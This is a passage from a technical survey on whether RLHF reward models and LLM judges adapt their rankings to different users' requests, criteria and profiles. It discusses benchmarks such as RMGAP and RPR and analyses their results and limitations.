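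Like distributional preference learning, this method works without any record of who chose what, and it has a similar limit. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every comparison between two options splits evenly. The same is true if half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though half the users now put B first and nobody did before. Halpern and colleagues accept that comparisons can't distinguish such cases and aim only to match the share of users who prefer each option in a comparison. They suggest that a chatbot could choose among the functions according to a preference the user declares, since the set of functions doesn't show which one fits a given user.

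### Judging the response without the request

Stating a preference in the prompt helps only if the reward model uses the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why ordinary training does little to make it do so. A given pair of responses usually appears in the data with only one prompt. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, and the model can widen that gap using features of the responses alone, such as length.

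They tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, using two datasets from its training. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values. This result is striking, but the experiment doesn't directly test preference generalization. When two recipes appear under a question about taxes, neither is a good answer, and it isn't obvious what the gap should be.

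Mao and colleagues then split the gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part. They define the prompt-free gap g as the amount to subtract so that what remains favours neither response on average:

average over prompts x of sigmoid( Δr(x) − g ) = 1/2

Here Δr(x) is the score gap under prompt x, and prompts count for more if they are more likely to have produced the two responses. For example, if the clinical explanation of a drug outscores the plain one by 3 points when a nurse asks and by 1 point when a patient asks, and both prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is 2. The prompt-related part is +1 for the nurse and −1 for the patient. The model's scores depend on who is asking, but it still ranks the clinical explanation first for both. The ranking reverses only when the prompt-related part has the opposite sign from the prompt-free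 part and is larger in size.

Mao and colleagues also use the split during training. They update the model first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and return the others to the pool for later. In one experiment, they built a dataset in which the longer response was chosen 80% of the time. A small reward model with ordinary training averaged 50.6% on the original RewardBench, and one trained in the new order averaged 55.8%. With a larger model and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the average rose from 72% to 82%. The split assumes that the two parts simply add up, which they acknowledge may not hold for every model. RewardBench has the same right answer for every user, so the gains show that the model uses the prompt better in general but don't show that it adjusts better to different users.

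### What reward models memorize

A reward model could in principle make up for crude general rules by memorizing difficult cases. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that memorization mostly goes elsewhere. They measured how much more likely a model is to predict a choice correctly if that choice was in its training data:

memorization = P(correct, pair in training) − P(correct, pair held out)

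The researchers used two datasets designed to capture diverse preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, and the English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from roughly 770 people in India and the United States. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each person's choices were used to train 20 of these models and held out from the other five. A smaller set of PRISM runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results.

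The models were not very accurate, at 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. Accuracy had peaked at 65% and 72% after one pass through the data, but the researchers made three passes to study memorization, so their models probably memorized more than a carefully tuned model would.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these results from features of each pair, and estimated how much each feature contributed. The margin by which people preferred the chosen response strongly predicted success on training pairs, but was a much weaker predictor on held-out pairs. Its average contributions on training and held-out pairs were 0.35 and 0.11 respectively for PRISM, and 0.83 and 0.38 for Community Alignment. So the models mainly memorized pairs with a clear winner. The training loss included the margin on PRISM, which may have contributed to this result, but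 not on Community Alignment.

The loss function makes a single ranking for everyone unsurprising. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693. If everyone prefers the same response, widening the gap between the scores can bring the loss close to zero. If users split 60–40 and the model can't tell the users apart, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where it is still 0.673. Learning about the disputed pair therefore lowers the loss by only 0.02, compared with up to 0.69 for the undisputed pair. Pooling users' data encourages shortcuts because the model can barely reduce its loss on disputed pairs unless the input includes something about the user.

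The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were made. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, and the identity of the language model was the strongest predictor of memorization. The reward models favoured the style of certain language models and had to memorize the cases in which a person preferred a different one. In Community Alignment, all responses come from one language model, but predictions for people with at most a secondary education were much worse when their choices were not in the training data. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result. It is unclear whether this group has different tastes or the second round differed in some other way.

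On held-out pairs, the reward models followed simple rules, mainly favoring longer responses and responses that comply with the request. In PRISM, the pairs that needed the most memorization included some whose chosen response was a single word. On politically charged questions, where the better response can depend on the user's views, accuracy was moderate whether or not the pair was in training. These are all associations, and each held-out estimate comes from only five runs, so they don't establish which feature causes a given score.

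### Length, lists and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested surface features more directly by changing one at a time. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content as close to the original as possible. They used 100 questions for each feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair of answers. The reward models and chatbot judges favoured the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

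The size of a reward model's preference doesn't show whether it is a mistake. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time. The annotators of the training data had favored jargon only slightly, choosing the response with more of it 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, the correlation with human choices on the rewritten pairs was weakly negative (−0.12), while the correlation with the reward model's choices was +0.36.

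A reward model that generally scores jargon higher will rank the clinical explanation first for every patient. Correcting it towards what most people prefer could make it rank the plain explanation first for every nurse. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* could create a similar problem. It splits a model's internal representation in two and bases the reward only on the part meant to exclude features such as length and flattery. This made reward models more robust, but if it removed all information about length, the model could no longer recognize the short recipe that an experienced cook wants.

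### Why implicit reward models depend on exact words

Implicit reward models have a further shortcut because of how they compute the reward. A scalar model's internal representations tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings, so raising the score of "I agree with that" usually also raises the score of "Yes, that's my view". An implicit model's reward is based on the probability of each successive word, and the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. Making "I" more likely as the opening word therefore leaves less probability for "Yes". Razin and colleagues show mathematically that training on one response can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

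One experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four responses expressing agreement were always chosen, and four expressing disagreement were always rejected. Scalar and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the scalar models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy was about 2%, far below chance, because they ranked nearly all the paraphrases backwards.

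The experiment is an extreme case because its training data had only eight distinct responses. In the researchers' broader tests with paraphrased and translated responses, implicit models averaged 60.2% and scalar models 66.5%. Even so, a preference for plain language or brevity can be satisfied by countless different wordings, and a model that has tied it to particular words will miss most of them.

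### What more data can fix

More training data can reduce a reward model's reliance on shortcuts, such as preferring longer responses, if the added pairs contradict the shortcut. Adding more pairs in which the longer response usually wins will only reinforce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to show the bias. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on RewardBench changed little.

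To help a reward model generalize across preferences, the obvious addition to its training data is the same pair of responses under a different request, with the labels reversed, because a rule that looks only at the responses can't get both versions right. Mao and colleagues tried something similar by copying existing pairs, adding a demand for the longest or shortest possible response to the prompt, and swapping the labels to match. After ordinary training on the mixture, the model relied on length and came to favour responses that people had originally rejected. Its RewardBench average was 46.4%, against 52.0% without the added pairs. Training first on pairs with small gaps in prompt-free reward, the part of the score that depends only on the response, brought the average back to 51.6%. Reversed pairs evidently need some care, since a demand about length can itself introduce a new length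 shortcut.

More comparisons of the usual kind can't undo pooling. The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, and even then the order in the three-response example is B, A, C. Additional labels can teach the model what different people want only if it also has an input that distinguishes the users, such as a stated preference, a profile or a record of past choices.

At that point the number of people matters as well as the number of labels, as the variance formula showed. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives the full bound for reward models that take the user as an input. With m raters, n comparisons from each and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

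|loss over all users − loss on the training data| ≤ (1/(3m)) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

B is again the variance between raters and W the average variance among one rater's comparisons. With the earlier values of 0.04 and 0.20, and δ set to 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.338 |
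| 10 | Unlimited | 0.334 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.043 |

Even unlimited extra work from the same ten people barely lowers the bound, but adding raters shrinks it towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. This version of the bound applies to a model fixed in advance. When training selects a model from many candidates, the bound also grows with their variety. Letting the ranking depend on the user adds variety, so if everyone agreed, a user-aware model would generally need more data than an ordinary one to do as well.

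For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one comparison. But a developer who wants the model to infer tastes from past choices needs more than one comparison per rater, because a single choice leaves no history to learn from.

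## How well do reward models re-rank the same responses when the request changes?

Pairing the same responses with a different request and reversing the labels is useful for testing a reward model as well as training it. Zhou and Li did this on a larger scale in May 2026 with RMGAP, a benchmark of 1,097 sets of four responses. Each response in a set is the right one for one of four requests, so a model can do well only by changing its ranking as the request changes.

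### How Zhou and Li built the benchmark

They began with 5,551 prompts from seven existing datasets. They removed prompts that weren't in English and prompts that assign the chatbot a persona, which could interfere with the preferences they planned to add. Deleting duplicates and near-duplicates left 3,371 candidates in four domains. The Chat prompts came from a general chatbot test, the Reasoning prompts from sets of math and programming problems, and the Writing prompts from two writing benchmarks. The Safety prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous. A chatbot should answer all of them, so this domain tests the style of an answer rather than when to refuse.

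Language models then answered each prompt in four different styles. Zhou and Li describe a style by its formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Each of these five dimensions has five levels (formality, for example, runs from casual to highly formal), which gives 3,125 possible style profiles. The distance between two profiles is the sum of their differences in level, so it can't exceed 20. For each prompt, an algorithm picked four profiles that were at least 8 apart.

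The conciseness setting clearly affected response length, which averaged 528 tokens (words or word fragments) at the tersest level and 1,117 at the most verbose.

The four responses should differ in style but not in substance. Two language models reviewed every set, and GPT-5.1 resolved their disagreements. A set was kept only if it scored at least 7 out of 10 for average quality, variety of style, and agreement in meaning. In the Reasoning domain, programs also checked the mathematical answers and ran the code against tests.

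A language model then received all four responses and wrote a realistic request for each one, describing a situation that only that response would suit. Its instructions ruled out explicit style labels such as "formal" or "concise". The same three reviewers graded the requests for clarity, how strongly they favoured the intended response, and how well they matched its content. The threshold of 7 applied to the average over the four requests, so one poor request could pass with three good ones, as with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1.

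Finally, a language model paraphrased each request twice, which makes twelve prompts for every set and 13,164 in all. People checked a 20% sample.

About a third of the 3,371 candidates made it into the benchmark. Only 16% of the Safety candidates did, compared with 42% to 47% in the other domains. One likely reason is that Zhou and Li dropped a whole Safety set if any of its four responses was a refusal.

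### The armed robbery set

One set from the Safety domain concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". The table summarizes its four requests and the response that counts as correct for each.

| Request | Intended style | Matching response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A precise, objective definition for documents in a criminal case | Highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective, loosely organized | Two sentences in legal language |
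| 2. A conversational explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, with examples and consequences | Casual, verbose, everyday vocabulary, highly subjective, rigorously structured | A chatty account that imagines a bank robbery and then lists elements of the crime |
| 3. The basics, without jargon, for someone who has never heard of it | Informal, medium length, everyday vocabulary, subjective, fragmented | Three plain sentences |
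| 4. A detailed legal analysis covering elements, methods and the reasons for heavy penalties | Highly formal, verbose, everyday vocabulary, balanced, rigorously structured | A long formal paragraph on the elements and penalties |

To get all four right, a model has to distinguish the lawyer's short definition from the full legal analysis, and the teenagers' explanation from the beginner's.

The requests in this set also come close to naming the style they want, although the model that wrote them was instructed to avoid this. The request for the court documents contains the word "objective", one of the benchmark's style labels, and the workshop request mentions a conversational tone. The set therefore tests stated preferences more than its design suggests. Going by the labels, the styles for requests 2 and 4 are also only 6 levels apart (4 of formality and 2 of objectivity), below the stated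 minimum of 8.

A bigger problem is that the workshop request asks for the potential consequences of armed robbery, but the matching response doesn't mention any. The response to request 4 does, including long prison sentences. It would bore the teenagers, but ranking it first for covering the consequences would be defensible, and a reward model that did so would still be marked wrong. One example can't show how common such cases are, but it suggests that some of the errors in the results come from the labels and that 100% isn't a realistic target.

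### Measuring consistency

Zhou and Li compute pairwise and best-of-four accuracy over all 13,164 prompts, so each phrasing of a request counts separately.

Ranking consistency uses the three phrasings together. If C is the set of 4,388 requests, and π(x) is the order in which a model ranks the four responses under phrasing x, then:

ranking consistency = (1/|C|) · Σ_c I( π(x_c1) = π(x_c2) = π(x_c3) )

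Here x_c1 is the original wording of request c, and x_c2 and x_c3 are its paraphrases.

The earlier *reWordBench* (2025) changes RewardBench in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, and reports that leading reward models lose a good deal of accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Changing only the format of the answers to mathematical problems could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%. In that benchmark, the better response stays the same after every change, whereas in RMGAP a model should ignore some changes to the request and re-rank the responses after others.

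### Results for the 24 configurations

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, where a configuration is a model together with a way of getting scores from it. Eight are scalar reward models and two are implicit ones. The other 14 use general-purpose language models in four ways:

- The yes/no method asks whether a response is good and uses the probability of the word "YES" as the score.
- The rating method asks for a whole number from 1 to 10.
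- The list method shows all four responses and asks for a ranking.
- The likelihood method asks nothing and uses the probability that the model itself would have written the response.

The accuracy figures below are percentages averaged over the four domains. "Small" models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the large models are DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B.

| Method | Configurations | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
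|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking | (calculated) | 50 | 25 |
| Scalar | 8 | 50.0 to 70.0 | 25.2 to 49.2 |
| Yes/no, small | 2 | 66.8 to 67.1 | 43.8 to 44.3 |
| Likelihood, small | 2 | 59.9 to 61.3 | 36.1 to 37.2 |
| List, small | 3 | 50.1 to 58.2 | 24.9 to 36.8 |
| List, large | 2 | 67.8 to 69.8 | 46.8 to 49.3 |
| Rating, small | 3 | 30.0 to 45.0 | 9.6 to 21.6 |
| Rating, large | 2 | 52.5 to 58.1 | 29.2 to 34.6 |
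| Implicit | 2 | 54.5 to 55.4 | 29.9 to 31.1 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, ranking whole lists, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%, but Skywork was only 0.11 points behind. Even if all 13,164 prompts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the two models are effectively tied on best-of-four accuracy. Skywork was far more consistent, at 57.95% compared with 16.34% for Qwen.

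The best models get about two of the four requests in each set right. A fixed ranking, which ignores the request, gets one, so the best models do use the request. But they still miss about half of the cases, even though each request was written to point to a single response.

A reward model can change its scores when the request changes without re-ranking the responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested reward models, including several from RMGAP, on prompts whose responses people had rated for helpfulness. The average score a model gave a prompt's responses correlated with their average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced the real prompt, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models evidently use the prompt to set the general level of their scores, but this does not count toward a model's RMGAP score.

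### Consistency without accuracy

Consistency is misleading on its own. The two implicit models had consistency of 55.87% and 58.76%, about the same as the best Skywork model, but they chose the right response only about 30% of the time. A model whose rankings depend little on the request will tend to produce such results, because paraphrasing the request will barely change its rankings.

Zhou and Li compare one of these models, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, with a scalar model built on the same language model. The scalar model did better on all three measures, including best-of-four accuracy (39.3% against 31.1%). They conclude that a dedicated scoring layer works better than an implicit reward. The result supports this, but it is a single comparison, and unlike Razin and colleagues, Zhou and Li don't establish that both models were trained on the same data with the same loss.

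The high consistency of the implicit models is compatible with the earlier finding that such models depend on the exact words of a response. Razin and colleagues tested that by paraphrasing the responses, while RMGAP changes only the request.

At the other extreme, one of the eight scalar models had a consistency of 0.60%, while the other seven had between 49% and 60%. That model is almost certainly RM-Mistral-7B, whose accuracy alone couldn't show whether its ranking was fixed or random. With so little consistency, its rankings must have been close to random. A technical fault in running it could explain this as well as anything it learned.

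### Why ratings fall below chance

All three small models that rated responses from 1 to 10 had a pairwise accuracy below 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 30.0%. This is odd, because a model that ignored the request would get 50%. Taken at face value, the result means these models tend to prefer the wrong response.

Ties are a more likely explanation, though this is an inference because Zhou and Li don't report how many there were. Their formula counts a tie as an error, and whole-number ratings produce many ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate responses with single digits. Even after averaging ten ratings per response, 27% and 36% of the pairs that shared a prompt were tied.

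If a share t of pairs is tied and the model is right on a share a of the others, then:

pairwise accuracy = (1 − t) · a

If Llama-3.1-8B chose at random whenever it didn't tie (a = 0.5), it would have to tie on 40% of pairs to score 30.0%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8% with ratings and 66.8% with the yes/no method. If it was right on 66.8% of the untied pairs, it must have tied on about 34% of all pairs, which is within the range for the Claude models. Under these assumptions, giving half a point for each tie would raise Llama to 50% and Qwen to about 61%.

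The results for other methods fit this explanation. A ranked list can't contain ties, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.1%, almost exactly chance, when it ranked responses in a list. The yes/no method uses a probability, which is rarely the same for two responses.

Two features of the rating method make ties especially likely in RMGAP. If a model fails three times to return a usable number, the response gets a 5. More importantly, the instructions tell the model to judge whether a response addresses the request directly and comprehensively and is accurate and useful, but they don't mention whether it suits the person asking. The reviewers had selected the four responses for having much the same meaning, so a model that follows these instructions could reasonably give all of them an 8.

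Ties may also have inflated consistency. The large models had a consistency of 40% to 42% with ratings, much higher than with lists. If tied responses stay in their original order, a model that gives every response an 8 under all three phrasings would be perfectly consistent.

### The effect of method and size

Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, had a pairwise accuracy of 43.8% with ratings, 58.2% with lists, 61.3% with likelihood and 66.8% with the yes/no method. This 23-point range is wider than the gap between the best and worst scalar models, so a generative model's low score in RMGAP may reflect how the researchers obtained its judgment more than its ability to distinguish between responses.

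The likelihood result is surprisingly good for a method that involves no training on preferences. The score is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, given the request. The weights start at 1 and shrink by 7% with each token, so nearly 90% of the total weight in a long response falls on the first 30 tokens. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right response 37.2% of the time, more often than either implicit model. The opening of a response often shows its style. For example, the workshop explanation begins by saying that armed robbery, "you know", is basically using a weapon to steal.

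The model that wrote each request was given the response it was meant to fit, and may have copied its vocabulary or tone. A reward model could then pick the right response by matching words, without accounting for what teenagers or lawyers need. The paraphrases remove some of this overlap but keep the meaning, and often the tone. Zhou and Li don't measure how accurate word matching alone would be.

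Zhou and Li also tested whether larger models do better and concluded that the gain is limited. Qwen3-235B with lists beat Qwen2.5-7B with the yes/no method by only 3.0 points on pairs and 5.5 on best-of-four. But this comparison changes the method as well as the size. With lists for both, best-of-four accuracy rose from 33.7% for Qwen3-8B to 49.3% for Qwen3-235B. With ratings, it rose from 21.6% to 34.6%. Size seems to help a lot when the method stays the same. Zhou and Li didn't run the large models with the yes/no method, which worked best for small models, so the benchmark may understate what large models can do.

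When asked to rank all the responses at once, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same ranking under all three phrasings for only 1.64% of requests, and the large models did so for 10% to 16%. Zhou and Li attribute this inconsistency to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders, which makes the output sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

They didn't test this explanation, and the order of the responses may also explain the inconsistency. They shuffled the four responses before showing them to the model, to reduce position bias. If they reshuffled for each phrasing, as seems likely, the models saw a different order each time as well as a different wording. Nandakishore's generative judge often changed its decision when two responses swapped places, so the shuffle could account for much of the inconsistency. Repeating one phrasing with several shuffles would show how much. The shuffle can't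 affect scalar models, which score each response separately, so the gap in consistency between Skywork and Qwen partly reflects the shuffle, which could affect only one of them.

Some of the inconsistency may also be only in the order of the three wrong responses. The share of requests that keep the same top response under all phrasings would be more informative for best-of-N sampling, and Zhou and Li could calculate it from their existing rankings.

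### Differences between domains

The next table gives best-of-four accuracy, in percent, for three of the stronger configurations.

| Domain | Sets | Average response length (tokens) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B, list | Qwen2.5-7B, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 397 | 775 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Safety | 222 | 412 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 46.3 |
| Writing | 253 | 1,454 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 36.9 |
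| Reasoning | 225 | 512 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 41.8 |

Zhou and Li describe Reasoning as difficult for every type of model. They suggest that mathematical derivations and explanations of code leave less room for differences of style, which makes the responses hard to tell apart. This is plausible for the Skywork model, whose accuracy is 14 points lower on Reasoning than on Chat. But Qwen3-235B's accuracy is only about 5 points lower, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did better on Reasoning than on any other domain when it ranked lists (37.2%, against 34.8% on Chat). If the responses were too similar, these models should have done poorly on Reasoning too. The reviewers also required a high score for variety of style in every domain, which should have removed the most uniform sets before the test.

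The scalar models' training may be part of the reason. Most preference pairs in mathematics and programming rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, so training on them does little to teach a model which of two correct proofs suits a beginner. This is also a guess, but researchers could test it by training the same model with and without those pairs.

For Writing, Zhou and Li suggest that long responses vary more in format and phrasing, which distracts generative models from the style that matters. By contrast, they describe scalar models as remaining strong. The Skywork model does score higher on Writing than on Reasoning, but 11 points lower than on Chat, so Writing is difficult for it too.

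Length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Chat responses are about 50% longer than Reasoning responses, yet Qwen2.5-7B with the yes/no method did 8 points better on Chat than on Reasoning. The sharpest fall was with ratings, where the same model's pairwise accuracy dropped from 41.8% on Reasoning to 33.0% on Writing. Ties could be responsible if a model gives most competent writing the same rating. Comparing long and short responses within the Writing domain would test the length explanation more fairly. Zhou and Li tested only one of the explanations they offer for their results, the one about model size.

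### Stronger judges

All 24 configurations use open models, none of them from 2026. The closest evidence on stronger judges comes from *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models rank responses by how fully they follow an instruction. It has 842 instructions with about seven responses each. Human annotators or checking programs determined which of an instruction's constraints each response met. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

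Wen and colleagues score the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every labelled pair is in the right order, 0 if right and wrong orders balance, and −1 if every pair is reversed. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. When the judges compared whole responses without a checklist, the results included the following:

| Judge | Kendall correlation | Approximate share of pairs in the right order (%) |
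|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 64 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 57 |

The last two judges also appear in RMGAP, where their pairwise accuracy is nearly equal, at 67.8% for DeepSeek (using lists) and 68.0% for Skywork. Here DeepSeek is well ahead, even though the Skywork model was the best dedicated reward model that Wen and colleagues tested. The lead that scalar models have in RMGAP therefore doesn't carry over to this related task.

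Wen and colleagues don't reuse the same responses under a different instruction, so their results can't show whether a judge would reverse its ranking. Many of their constraints, such as a required number or format, are also more concrete than a preference for plain language.

They also gave the general-purpose models better conditions. These judges compared responses two at a time, and a rating system like the one used in chess combined the results into a ranking. Some could also reason before answering, whereas Zhou and Li's list prompt forbids any text besides the ranking. When judges compared whole responses, switching reasoning off lowered the correlation modestly, from 0.270 to 0.253 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.129 to 0.106 for Qwen-3-32B.

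Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini were already well behind the best models by late 2026, so current judges could probably score well above the 49% in RMGAP. Style may remain one of the harder parts, though. When Wen and colleagues had judges check constraints one by one, the judges generally did better on constraints about numbers and format, and they fell furthest short of people on constraints about style and the situation in which a response would be used.

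## Do reward models follow a criterion or principle given in words?

In RMGAP, the reward model has to infer what the user wants from the request itself. A developer can also leave the request unchanged and give the reward model a separate written criterion, such as "favour plain language". This criterion is z in r(x, z, y), and changing it alone should change the ranking. One reward model could then serve many users without retraining.

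Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models follow a criterion or principle given in words in 2024, using the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset. Each example has one request, two responses and two contexts, and the better response changes with the context.

### Pineapple on pizza

One request in RPR is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers the fruit's vitamins and the dish's invention in Canada in the 1960s, and response B covers sales and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is nutritional facts and history, and B should win if it is the economic impact on the food industry.

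Each criterion also comes as a scenario describing the person behind the request. In the scenario for A, a high school student is writing the essay for a nutrition class. In the scenario for B, a student is preparing for a business competition.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly all of this data. For each request, it proposed two criteria from different categories, such as humour or legal compliance, and wrote a good response to suit each. Its instructions ruled out direct opposites, such as concise and detailed. In a separate step, GPT-4 Turbo reviewed the proposals and rejected any that seemed doubtful. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no requests in common. The researchers judged 100 test cases of each kind without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched the labels in 97% of the cases with criteria and 95% of those with scenarios.

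The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models they tested.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49 | 85.0 | 74.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on RPR | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

If each pair had appeared under both criteria, a scalar model without context would have scored exactly 50%. The small deviations from 50% suggest that each pair appeared under only one criterion. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how often a model reverses its ranking when the criterion changes. With an accuracy of 90.1%, GPT-4 Turbo could be right under both criteria for 80.2% to 90.1% of pairs.

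The fine-tuned version is a context-aware reward model, a scalar model trained to score a response given a written context. Its training set had about 34,000 comparisons, including some ordinary ones with a generic context such as "Overall quality". Part of its lead comes from training on the same kind of data as the test. But when Pitis and colleagues trained the same model on three other datasets, without RPR, it still scored 93.1% with criteria and 86.1% with scenarios, higher than GPT-4 Turbo on both.

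Before fine-tuning, RM-Mistral-7B clearly used the context. This also casts doubt on a result in RMGAP, where a model of the same name ranked responses no better than chance, and makes a technical fault in the RMGAP run more likely.

### Why a criterion is easier to use than a scenario

Every model in the table did worse with scenarios than with criteria. A criterion names the feature that matters, so the model only has to check which response has more of it. With a scenario, the model must first infer what the person would value, and errors in that inference add to errors in predicting the choice. A scenario can also contain details irrelevant to the choice.

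The scenarios probably reveal more of the criterion than the researchers intended. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to imply the criterion without stating it, but the nutrition student's scenario includes a request for credible nutritional information and historical context, which nearly repeats the criterion. A scenario that mentioned only the student and the class would be a harder test.

RM-Mistral-7B did 12 points worse with scenarios than with criteria. Training on the three other datasets narrowed this gap to 7 points, and training on RPR narrowed it to 2. The 2-point gap may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the way GPT-4 Turbo turns criteria into scenarios.

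GPT-4 Turbo had the widest gap in the table, at 15 points, and ties may be part of the reason. It rated responses in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the researchers broke ties at random. The Llama models had finer scores, calculated from the probabilities of the possible ratings.

### Asking for bad responses

A criterion is a harder test when it conflicts with general quality. Pitis and colleagues tried two such criteria on Preference Bench, where the labels usually favor the better response overall. One described a nonsense game in which the response should make no sense and the rating should be random. The other asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models still agreed with the ordinary labels.

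| Model | No criterion | Nonsense | Bad example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0 | 87.6 | 71.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on RPR | 91.3 | 54.2 | 29.3 |

The request for bad examples hardly changed the small Llama model's choices, at least three quarters of which must have stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo did much better. Its agreement fell to 30.9%, though a full reversal of its usual choices would have lowered it to 14.6%.

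The nonsense results are harder to interpret. The researchers treat 50% as ideal, but a model could reasonably prefer the less sensible response, which would push agreement below 50%. GPT-4 Turbo could also have reached 49.3% by rating both responses equally, so that the random tie-break decided between them.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a more realistic version with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They had a language model rewrite criteria to mean the opposite and kept the conversation and response the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have changed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another.

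The judge also struggled when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and varied the response. When they compared a response written to satisfy the criterion with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of cases, though some of the rewritten texts may have been faulty. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current judges.

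Even the numbering of a rubric can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels, kept the descriptions, and converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement with the original scores was no higher than the judge's agreement with itself. Often a judge's scores depended on the numbers as well as the descriptions.

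### One description for many requests

An RPR criterion applies to a single request, but a person's tastes often carry over to other requests. Pitis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write five user profiles and choose between the responses in the RPR test set as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo also made choices for each user on a small sample of the training set, then inferred the user's profile from 2 to 32 of those choices. The context-aware model used the inferred profile to predict the user's choices in the test set.

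| Information about the user | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8 |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7 |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6 |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2 |
| True profile | 80.3 |

A profile inferred from 32 choices gave 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave. For two users whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31% and 37% without a profile to about 76% with 32 choices. For another user, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and the true profile gave only 67.2%.

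These users were simulated, and GPT-4 Turbo both made their choices and inferred their profiles. Real people are probably less consistent and harder for a language model to describe.

### RewardAnything and its benchmark

Yu and colleagues designed RewardAnything, a generative reward model with 8 billion parameters, to follow principles it was not trained on. They wrote 200 principles by hand on content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as preferring clear and concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench.

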